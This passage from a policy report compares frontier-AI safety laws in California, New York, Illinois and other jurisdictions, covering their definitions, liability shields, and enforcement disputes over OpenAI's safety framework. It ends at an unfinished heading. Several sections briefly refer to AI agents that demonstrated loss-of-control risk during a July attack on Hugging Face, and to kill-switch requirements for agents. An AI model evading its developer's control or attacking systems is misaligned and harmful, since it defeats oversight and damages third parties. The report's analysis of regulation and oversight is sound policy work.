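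Several other provisions have no counterpart in SB 53:

- A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the system and can write rules.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office. Operating a frontier model in New York without one can cost $1,000 a day.
- Universities doing academic research are exempt, as is Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.
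- The law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not unduly burden trade with other states. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the territorial limit in New York's law gives it a better chance than California's of surviving a challenge on that ground.

### Six bills in Illinois

Illinois legislators tried SB 1047's vocabulary first. Representative Daniel Didech introduced HB 3506 in February 2025, five months after Newsom's veto. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) would have required a published protocol, a public risk report every 90 days and a yearly outside audit. The bill did not become law.

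A year later, with SB 53 signed and New York's amendment public, four more bills arrived within a few days of one another.

| Bill | Wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HB 3506 (February 2025) | SB 1047's "critical harm" and safety protocol | Not enacted |
| SB 3261 (February 2026) | SB 53's definitions, plus child safety and a release ban | Went to a Senate subcommittee |
| SB 3312 (February 2026) | SB 53's definitions, plus a public computing cluster | Missed a deadline on 22 May 2026 |
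| HB 4799 (February 2026) | SB 53's title and computing cluster | Went to the House Rules Committee |
| SB 3444 (February 2026) | SB 1047's terms, as conditions for avoiding liability | Sent back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 |
| SB 315 (new text, May 2026) | SB 53's definitions, New York's disclosure rules and an audit | Became law |

SB 3312 and HB 4799 are the clearest copies of the California law. Both would have created "ILCompute", an Illinois version of CalCompute. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) also uses the California law's name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

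#### The child-safety version

Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, wrote both SB 3312 and SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The latter repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and adds a "child safety risk", the risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 53 similarly covers conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it.

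Companies would have covered both risks in one published plan. But the child-safety part applied to chatbots with at least a million monthly users whose providers had $25 million in revenue, so a company with no frontier model could have been subject to it. The drafters used the structure of a catastrophic-risk law, with its assessments, plan and incident reports, to address harms to individual children.

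The bill was also stricter than SB 53 on catastrophe. It would have barred large developers from using or releasing a model if this would pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", bringing back the release ban that New York had just deleted. Its definition of an incident was wider too, covering theft of model weights whether or not anyone was hurt, and loss of control that either caused injury or demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

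Under that wording, the one disputed question about the Hugging Face break-in would have been whether the risk had increased, and the absence of injuries would not have settled it. Munis reports that Anthropic supported this bill, so at least one leading company was willing to accept a release ban in early 2026.

### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 dated from January 2025, but the text that became law was added later, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the enacting clause. The Senate adopted four floor amendments and passed the bill on 21 May 2026, and the legislature finished work on it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* records a Senate vote of 52 to 5.

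Edly-Allen sponsored Illinois's SB 315 in the Senate, and Didech sponsored it in the House. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill unanimously and that all five senators who opposed it were Republicans. In California, nine senators had voted against SB 1047 on final passage. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing.

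The main objection came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, and concerned the yearly audit. TechNet's Ninia Linero told a committee that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The worry is fair because the profession is young, but it is weaker because the auditors would judge only the company's compliance and not the model's safety.

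Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, thought checking compliance was not enough and wanted outside evaluators to judge the risks themselves.

At the signing, Didech said that the harms were real, citing the first "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI systems in an attack on a municipal water utility. His bill probably covers neither, because it adopted California's definition, including its limits on weapons and human-supervised attacks.

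### One definition in three statutes

Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modeled on the California and New York laws, as do press reports on the signing. The definitions of "catastrophic risk" in the three laws support this description.

| Part | California SB 53 | New York S 8828 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
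| Link to the developer | "will materially contribute to" | "will materially contribute to" | "will materially contribute to" |
| People killed or seriously injured | "more than 50 people" | "more than fifty people" | "more than 50 people" |
| Damage | "more than one billion dollars ($1,000,000,000)" | "more than one billion dollars" | "more than $1,000,000,000" |
| Loss of control | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |

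The states' definitions, including their exclusions, differ only in how drafters write numbers and capital letters.

#### What Illinois took from New York

SB 315 takes its whistleblower rules and the word "approaches" from California, and its 72-hour deadline, $1 million and $3 million penalties, and ownership disclosure from New York.

The disclosure section of New York's law penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but the law never defines that term. It defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The Illinois General Assembly's text has the same undefined term in the same place. This shared error is stronger evidence of copying than a shared definition would be, because drafters working independently might choose the same sensible phrase but are unlikely to make the same mistake.

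Both texts also call the company the "owner" at one point, a word that doesn't fit the rest of either law. New York's drafters may have adapted the section from a statute about the owners of something else.

Illinois improved some of the provisions it copied. Its reporting deadline starts only when a developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred, whereas New York's has two possible starting points. Illinois also requires summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable. SB 53 already banned local rules about catastrophic risk, and Illinois widened the ban to cover all local regulation of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the Illinois ban among the law's distinctive features.

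Illinois's rewording of "frontier developer" might also change who is covered, though the drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence. California covers someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. Illinois covers someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" it. The company in the earlier example, which adds 5 x 10^25 operations to another company's 6 x 10^25, seems to escape California's law because it never used 10^26 itself. In Illinois, a regulator could point out that the count for a model includes the original training run, and the company could reply that the computing power still has to be its own.

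### The same words as a liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444 used SB 1047's vocabulary for nearly the opposite purpose. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, calls the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

The text in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* confirms what news reports said about it. A developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it

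- did not cause them intentionally or recklessly,
- published a safety and security protocol and followed it up to the model's release,
- published a transparency report when it released the model.

This rule is under the heading "Frontier model transparency". "Critical harm" means almost the same as it did in New York's June bill, with the same thresholds of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

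New York required developers to prevent critical harms, while Illinois's SB 3444 would exempt them from paying for such harms.

Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent, and the company had carelessly skipped a cheap test that would have caught the problem. If 60 people die, their families can sue for ordinary negligence. If 150 die, the harm is "critical", and the families have to show that the company was reckless or had not met the publication conditions, so the company would face less legal risk from the larger disaster.

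SB 1047 covered a model only if it both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, while SB 3444 required only one of these. In a law that imposes duties, the broader definition would put more companies under regulation, but because SB 3444 had a different purpose, it would have protected more of them.

#### The case for it

OpenAI told Wired, in a statement Munis repeats, that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Illinois had no law requiring a safety plan in 2026, and the bill did give companies some incentive to publish and follow one, since they could otherwise lose the shield.

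The bill also addressed the complaint about different rules in each state. A company with a similar protocol could qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models. Compliance with another state's similar framework also counted. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

#### The case against

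Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when an activity is highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

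The conditions were light. The protocol could be a high-level summary, and the company's conduct after release affected the shield only if it was reckless. A company could skip the documents if it foresaw no material difference between its new model and one it had already evaluated.

*It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report in which Wisor said that 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His own side commissioned the poll. The question, as he described it, also left out the bill's conditions, so the figure probably overstates opposition to the bill.

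SB 3444 went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. By then OpenAI was supporting SB 315, which has no liability shield.

### Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah

Elsewhere the wording has spread without becoming law. CSIS compared the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, which belong to different stages of California's drafting.

| | Michigan HB 4668 | Massachusetts S 2630 |
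|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $100 million spent on computing in a year, with over $5 million on one model | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Casualties | 100 | 50 |
| Loss of control listed as a separate risk | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one |
| Incident reports | Developer decides whether and how | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
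| Status in June 2026 | Not close to approval | Early discussion |

Michigan's bill uses the older figure of 100 casualties, and its spending test resembles the one in the first RAISE Act. CSIS thinks the Michigan drafters may have had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, a model that reportedly cost only $6 million but relied on much more expensive experiments. Counting a year's spending would include those experiments, which addresses a weakness in California's threshold.

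Massachusetts has copied nearly all the numbers in California's SB 53, including the 15-day deadline. CSIS gives the same deadline for Illinois, but the version of SB 315 that both houses passed sets it at 72 hours.

In February 2026, Utah was considering a bill inspired by the California and New York laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). The writers work for the AI governance company Trustible and have a commercial interest in companies needing help with compliance. They expected many states to adopt the two laws wholesale, but so far only Illinois has done so.

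### Pressure from Washington

President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws directly threatened SB 53 and its copies, which mostly require disclosure. The order lists disclosure requirements among the rules that government lawyers should examine as possible unconstitutional limits on interstate commerce or speech.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state rules interfered with its work.

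The administration hasn't opposed every kind of safety rule. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the White House was studying an order that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have gone much further than any state law, since none requires approval before release, but the one issued in June was voluntary.

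#### Making room for a federal law

The states differ in how far a federal rule could replace their own. In New York, the new office may designate a federal standard that is at least as strict on incident reporting. A company that meets that standard doesn't have to report under the state's rules but must still send the state copies of its reports.

In Illinois, state officials must designate suitable federal rules, and complying with those rules can satisfy the whole act. Rules are suitable only if they require independent audits, so the act in effect sets out what Illinois wants from Congress. But the act can't bind Congress, which could override it with a weaker law.

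CSIS found that the core elements of the state laws were already inspiring a possible federal bill. A federal statute could spread the states' wording nationwide by adopting California's framework, but it could also end their control over that wording by forbidding them to add to it. According to Dougherty, the large developers would have preferred a federal framework from the start.

### Why the wording spread

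CSIS says that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts, but gives no details about drafts. The best public example of coordination is from September 2026, when Wiener, Bores and Didech jointly called on AI companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. Their three states had already passed their laws by then, so the joint call shows that the sponsors work together now, but not whether they shared drafts in 2025.

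The evidence about the role of advocates is slightly better. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 in California, testified in Illinois in April 2026 and helped shape SB 315. CSIS adds that many of the same civil society groups, some of which share funders, worked on both the state bills and the EU's Code of Practice. People who had already argued over the details of a definition had good reason to propose it to the next legislature.

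Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the three states could lead on "aligned frameworks" and create a "de facto national direction of travel". Illinois legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. A company that has to comply in all three spends less if they share one definition. TechNet warned the same committee that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier".

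Sponsors and advocates want each new law to do more, while companies want it to match the last one. The enacted laws reflect both aims. The definitions, which determine who must comply and what counts as a catastrophe, hardly changed between states, but the duties grew. New York shortened the reporting deadline and raised the penalties, and Illinois added an audit requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the audit, which suggests that they cared more about uniform definitions than about having the fewest duties.

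Fear of federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws, explains less. There is some evidence for it in New York. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and a law that matches California's is harder to attack as part of a patchwork of state laws. The act's territorial limit also looks like preparation for a lawsuit. But SB 53 already had its clause on federal standards before the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law two months after the White House asked Congress to override the states. Pritzker presented that law as an answer to federal inaction.

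Convenience alone probably explains some of the copying. SB 53 was public, a governor had signed it, and the largest companies were already complying or preparing to. A legislator who wanted an AI safety bill in February 2026 could take the text and change the name of the state, as seems to have happened with HB 4799.

California's September 2025 amendments, including the injury condition on loss of control, are now in three statutes. Illinois didn't use the wider definition available in SB 3261. If California's legislature passes AB 1, with its broader incident reporting and lower compute threshold, New York and Illinois will still have the old wording until their own legislatures change it.

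## States, provinces and regions outside the United States

New York and Illinois enacted California's terms within ten months of SB 53 becoming law. No province or state outside the United States appears to have done the same, though the evidence is solid only for Ontario and Goiás, a state in central Brazil.

That conclusion rests on nine web searches and one news search in English, French and Portuguese, covering Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia and Goiás. Each text was checked for a compute threshold, a definition of mass harm or a duty to keep a frontier safety plan. The search did not cover Alberta, the Brazilian state of Ceará, the Australian, Indian and German states, Chinese provinces and cities, or Galicia in Spain, so the terms may be in use there. Among the places not searched, Shanghai and Shenzhen adopted AI laws in 2022, before "frontier model" had its regulatory meaning,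 and Galicia passed one in 2025.

Even in Ontario, the search could have missed something. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Bills from 44th Parliament, 1st Session* lists public bills up to number 139, and only one has "artificial intelligence" in its title. But searching titles for that phrase would miss the province's AI law, whose title mentions digital security, trust and privacy instead. A clause on frontier models in a budget bill or a ministerial directive would be just as hard to find.

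### Ontario

Ontario's government tabled Bill 194 on 13 May 2024, eight days before the California Senate passed SB 1047. Bill 194 received royal assent on 25 November (Ontario Gazette, 2024), two months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ontario was therefore writing its AI law while California was debating critical harm.

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024*, the part of Bill 194 that deals with AI, applies to public bodies such as ministries, municipalities, school boards and children's aid societies. They may have to tell the public how they use AI, manage its risks, have a person oversee it and avoid uses that the government prohibits. The act places no duties on companies that train models and sell them to the public.

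Public bodies may also have to "develop and implement an accountability framework", which has a different purpose from SB 53's frontier AI framework despite the similar name. If a school board used AI to identify pupils who might drop out, its framework would cover that use, including who was responsible for it. The company that built the model would not have to write a framework.

The two laws share only the wording of their definition of AI. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That phrasing comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, so the resemblance suggests a common source rather than borrowing from California.

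Most of the AI duties also depend on regulations. The first regulations took effect on 1 July 2026, and the overview in the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* says they cover cyber security and school boards' handling of children's data. The AI sections still seem to lack regulations. The act also states that it creates no private law duty of care, so a patient harmed by a hospital's AI system couldn't rely on the act itself to sue for negligence.

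The minister responsible, Todd McCarthy, gave his reasons at the committee hearing recorded in Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP054* (2024). He cited ransomware attacks that had cost five hospitals more than $7.5 million, an attack on Toronto's public library, and the safety of children's data. He described consultations with technical experts, academics, chambers of commerce and public bodies. Chris Glover, an opposition member, complained that the summer's consultations had been private and that only the governing party had been invited.

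Outside critics didn't push the bill towards catastrophic risk either. The LCO, the province's law reform commission, made 11 recommendations on subjects including human rights, procedural fairness and criminal justice. These are sensible concerns about a government using AI to make decisions about people, but they have little to do with how a model is trained.

#### Two private members' bills

Rob Cerjanec introduced Ontario's Bill 61 as a private member's bill on 27 October 2025, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Such bills come from individual legislators rather than the government and seldom become law. Bill 61 lost its second-reading vote on 24 November, according to myparliament.ca's *Ontario Artificial Intelligence, Talent and Innovation Strategy Act, 2025*.

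Bill 61 came closest to the language of AI safety. The *Ontario Artificial Intelligence, Talent and Innovation Strategy Act, 2025* (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2025) included "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence" in its definition of AI, and reserved a seat for AI safety organisations on an advisory committee of up to 21 people. But the bill's stated purpose was to grow Ontario's economy, and only one of its twelve objectives mentioned safety. It treated superintelligence as another technology for the province to lead in, whereas safety research treats it as the extreme case of a system that people might not be able to control.

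Mike Schreiner, leader of the Ontario Green Party, introduced Bill 146 on 3 November 2026. It would stop companies from building or expanding AI data centres until an "AI Safety Advisory Council" was satisfied that Ontario law met ten objectives. *Ontario Green Party introduces bill proposing moratorium on AI data centres* (Noakes, 2026) reproduces all ten, which cover utility bills, fossil fuels, drinking water, farmland, local consent, Canadian control of data and similar matters, and none concerns what a model might do. Schreiner gave the environment, energy, health and jobs as his reasons for a pause.

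The bill would still affect model training more bluntly than SB 53 does. A company with an existing data centre in Ontario could train any model that its current capacity allowed, but nobody could add capacity to train a larger one. The council has no deadline, so the pause could last indefinitely.

### Quebec and British Columbia

Quebec's main document is a report to the government, not a law. In April 2023 the government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, its innovation council, to study how to regulate AI, and the council gathered nearly 250 experts. *Prêt pour l'IA*, the council's report, appeared in January 2024, a month before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it could not have drawn on that bill's definitions. But Anderljung and colleagues' paper and President Biden's order were already public.

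British Columbia's government has concentrated on children and violence. The shooter who killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge was later found to have used ChatGPT. In April 2026, Attorney General Niki Sharma said the province would look to set its own rules, as Manitoba was doing, if the federal government did not bring in protections for children on social media and AI chatbots (CFJC Today, *Feds need to bring in social media and AI protections for kids*, 2026).

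She also wanted "a clear national reporting threshold" for platforms that come across credible threats of violence, and told Global News that the federal legislation fell short of this. British Columbia is asking for a rule on when companies must report dangerous users, which California's SB 53 does not contain. SB 53's incident reports concern dangerous models, and none of their four categories would cover a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

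### Goiás and Maranhão

Goiás adopted its AI law, *Lei Complementar nº 205, de 19 de maio de 2025* (Estado de Goiás, 2025), on 19 May 2025. One of its principles bars public authorities from presuming any risk in lawful technologies that are still in development or not yet in use. A compute threshold is such a presumption, so state officials could hardly apply one without breaking the law.

Most of the law promotes AI. It gives open-source models preference in public projects, offers tax incentives for data centres that train models, and sets up a shared state computing centre, much like the CalCompute cluster in SB 53. It limits audits of AI systems to cases where they are absolutely necessary.

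The chapter on autonomous agents is stricter. The law defines these as systems that can make their own decisions and act without continuous human supervision, including those that carry out financial transactions. Developers can test them with real users in a supervised trial scheme if they

- limit the agent's goals and abilities in advance,
- keep a person able to intervene at once, which the law calls a "kill switch",
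- explain publicly what the agent does,
- get users' informed consent.

Outside the scheme, an agent must make clear that it is artificial and have effective human oversight, and accredited independent auditors must check its safety periodically.

Goiás requires a kill switch and outside audits, the two SB 1047 duties that California gave up, but applies them based on a system's autonomy rather than its scale. A small firm's agent that books and pays for hotel rooms would need audits, while a chatbot trained with 3 x 10^26 operations that only answered questions would fall outside the agent chapter. The oversight duty concerns harm to fundamental rights and sets no casualty or damage figure.

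The Goiás law may also have begun to spread. Assembleia Legislativa do Maranhão's *Projeto de Lei* (2025), a bill by the state deputy Carlos Lula, lists its aims in almost the same order as the Goiás law and begins with the same words, about driving sustainable technological development and competitiveness. The two texts could share an earlier source, but legislatures evidently also copy from each other outside the United States and in laws that are not about safety.

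### What the texts contain

| Text | Status | Subject | Compute threshold | Mass-harm definition | Frontier safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act | Law, November 2024 | Public bodies' use of AI, cyber security, children's data | No | No | No |
| Ontario Bill 61 | Private member's bill, lost November 2025 | Economic strategy | No | No | No |
| Ontario Bill 146 | Private member's bill, introduced November 2026 | Pause on AI data centres | None reported | None reported | None reported |
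| Goiás Complementary Law 205 | Law, May 2025 | Promotion of AI, rules for agents | None in Articles 1 to 55 | None in Articles 1 to 55 | None in Articles 1 to 55 |
| Maranhão bill | Member's bill, 2025 | Promotion of AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Quebec, *Prêt pour l'IA* | Commissioned report, January 2024 | Advice on regulating AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The Goiás text and Ontario's Bill 61 treat computing power as something to attract, and Bill 146 treats it as a burden on electricity and water supplies. None of the three treats it as a sign of danger.

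### Why the terms didn't cross the border

Timing explains part of the difference. Ontario's act and the Goiás law came before SB 53's final text of September 2025, so neither could have copied it. But SB 1047's definitions had been public since February 2024, and Bill 61 and Bill 146 came after SB 53.

#### The division of powers

A province or state might leave frontier models unregulated because the national constitution reserves the subject for the national government. This explanation fits Brazil fairly well. Its constitution reserves informatics and civil law for the federal legislature but lets states legislate on science, technology and innovation, which would explain why an AI law in Goiás takes the form of an innovation policy. The state evidently expected a challenge to the law, because *Nota Técnica* (2025) sets out the legal grounds for its validity.

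Limited legal power is a poor explanation for Canada. Provinces have wide powers over business, Sharma was prepared to regulate chatbots without Ottawa, and Bill 146 would stop private companies from building. American states also face serious doubts about their power over AI and a presidential order against their laws, but three legislated anyway.

#### Where the developers are

California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which helps explain why the first bill appeared there. But Illinois has the strictest of the three laws, and none of the leading developers has its headquarters there. Cohere, one of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, is based in Toronto, yet Ontario has no frontier law. Cohere may never have trained a model above 10^26 operations, so Ontario would have had few companies to regulate. A large market seems to be enough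 for a state to copy a law, but perhaps not to write the first one.

Chinese cities would be the best test of this explanation. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou and Z.ai in Beijing, so local rules on frontier models would be most likely in those cities.

#### National rules that already hold the concepts

This explanation is strongest for Europe. The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state, and only the European Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose models, including the 10^25 threshold, the wider list of risks and the power to designate smaller models. The Code of Practice also sets incident deadlines, such as five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A German Land or a Spanish region that set its own threshold would probably be breaking EU law. Regional laws in Europe are therefore unlikely to contain the terms, though confirming this would require reading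 them. South Korea's AI Basic Act likewise puts safety duties on models above a compute level that the national government sets.

China is a less clear case. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national framework, issued by a standards committee, that names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks. The framework isn't binding. The binding rules require companies to register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release, but they mainly target content and security harms.

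The nearest Chinese equivalent of a frontier safety plan is a voluntary framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, published in July 2025. The framework has no connection to city law, and it sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. In a June 2026 Chinese policy paper, Zhang and colleagues recommend making such plans compulsory, which implies that they weren't at the time. They describe an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and note that the definition in California's SB 53 is consistent with this.

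Canada is hard to fit into this explanation because it has no national frontier law. A general federal AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and the federal legislation of 2026 deals with chatbots and online platforms. Still, Canadian provinces seem to expect Ottawa to act. Sharma's position in April was that the province would step in if the national government didn't. Newsom took a similar position in his 2024 veto message, but American states have since stopped waiting for Congress.

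#### Who carried the terms

California's bills had sponsors who cared specifically about catastrophic risk, and one of them, the Secure AI Project, later helped shape the Illinois law. In Canada, people with similar concerns went to the federal government. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture and advises the campaign group ControlAI, told a parliamentary committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada was commenting on the federal chatbot bill when he called for more regulation in The Canadian Press' *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026).

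This may explain Ontario better than constitutional law does, though public records would not show private approaches to provincial ministers. Bill 61's seat for AI safety organisations suggests that its author knew of them, but there is no public sign that any of them offered him a definition.

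## Enforcement in California, New York and Illinois

California has been able to enforce SB 53 since 1 January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect a year later, so nearly all the evidence on how officials use these laws comes from California. That evidence consists mainly of two public accusations that OpenAI broke its own safety framework and one lawsuit that relies on much older law.

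### Who can sue, and for what

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four ways for a company to incur a penalty:

- failing to publish or send a document that the law requires,
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids,
- failing to report a critical safety incident,
- failing to follow its own framework.

In California, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The New York State Senate's text has the same four grounds for penalties and also leaves lawsuits to the state's attorney general, but it raises the maximum to $3 million for each violation after the first. Illinois copied both of New York's maximums.

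The California and New York penalty sections apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $40 million in yearly revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but neither section sets a penalty for failing to do so. California's Attorney General could probably still act, because the state's unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaking another statute.

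For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and neither penalty section defines a violation.

Members of the public can't sue for these penalties. New York's law expressly creates no private right of action. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, though the penalty section doesn't mention other kinds of lawsuit. Whistleblowing employees in California can go to court themselves, but according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), they can win only an injunction and legal fees under SB 53, not damages.

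Victims of an AI incident can still sue under ordinary law. New York's act does not change existing rights and remedies, though it preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. Hugging Face, for example, could sue OpenAI over the July break-in without relying on any AI statute.

### What officials can demand and publish

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, while the Attorney General can sue. The August 2025 draft would have had the Attorney General run the reporting system, review the reports and update the rules (Stanford Law School, 2025). Under the final law, the Office of Emergency Services may share reports with other state agencies, but the Attorney General could easily learn about an incident from the news instead.

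New York's law is a little better here because the office that receives the reports must at least consider passing them to the attorney general.

The enacted laws also omit a form of access that the vetoed SB 1047 would have provided. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to let the Attorney General see it. New York's current law has a five-year retention rule for redacted information, but its transparency section does not give officials a right to see that information. They would have to open an investigation and use their general powers.

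| Agency | What it receives | What it can compel | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Nothing under the reporting section | Yearly anonymised summary of incidents, from 2027 |
| California Attorney General | Disclosures from employees | Evidence, through general subpoena powers | Yearly anonymised summary of employee disclosures, from 2027 |
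| New York's new AI office | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk, ownership statements | Ownership statements and fees | List of registered companies; yearly report, from 2028 |

New York, like California, exempts incident reports from public-records requests. California's exemption also covers employees' disclosures, according to the California Legislature's bill digest.

New York's public-disclosure exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal risks "pursuant to" section 1421, the transparency section, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. California's law puts that duty in its transparency section, so New York's drafters probably copied the cross-reference without updating it. A journalist could argue that the reports are therefore open to the public, but a judge would more likely treat the section number as a drafting error.

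### The Midas Project's claims

Outsiders who think a company has broken its framework can only publicise the problem and hope that the Attorney General acts. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has publicly accused OpenAI of this twice.

#### February 2026

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about a month after the law took effect. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". He said the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

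OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

#### September 2026

The later accusation is easier to assess because the commitment was more specific. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, identifies as the document SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI undertook to assess each new model in four categories and give it a risk tier from one to three in each:

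- cyber offence,
- CBRN weapons,
- harmful manipulation,
- loss of control.

Each tier comes with safeguards that OpenAI promised to apply.

The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the models it had released since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. The system cards, which describe each model's tests, had no sections for the four categories.

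OpenAI had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI therefore seems to have published no formal assessment of the risk its agents had demonstrated in July.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, and that the newer May document explains how those practices align with regulatory requirements. OpenAI thus treats the May document more as a guide to its existing system than as a separate set of promises.

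A weakness of this answer is that SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments under that framework in each model's transparency report. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, it may have left required information out of the reports. If it never assigned them, it doesn't seem to have followed the framework. Its best defence is probably that the Preparedness evaluations assessed the same risks under different names, which could work for cyberattacks and weapons but is harder to argue for loss of control.

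Harmful manipulation is a weaker basis for a claim. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the same four categories, so OpenAI probably wrote one document for both jurisdictions. But SB 53's frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, which excludes manipulation, so OpenAI could argue that California has no power to enforce this part of its framework.

If a court agreed with the Midas Project about everything except manipulation, it would find three missing tiers for each of three releases, or nine omissions in total. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if the court counted one violation per release, or $9 million if it counted one per missing tier.

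The Attorney General doesn't appear to have announced a case over either accusation, though he could be investigating privately. The September claim supports one argument for published frameworks, because a small nonprofit could find the apparent gap by comparing public documents. The Midas Project would have had little to check if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

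In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two general laws in its caption. The unfair competition law prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to stop something that endangers the community, such as pollution.

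#### What Bonta alleges

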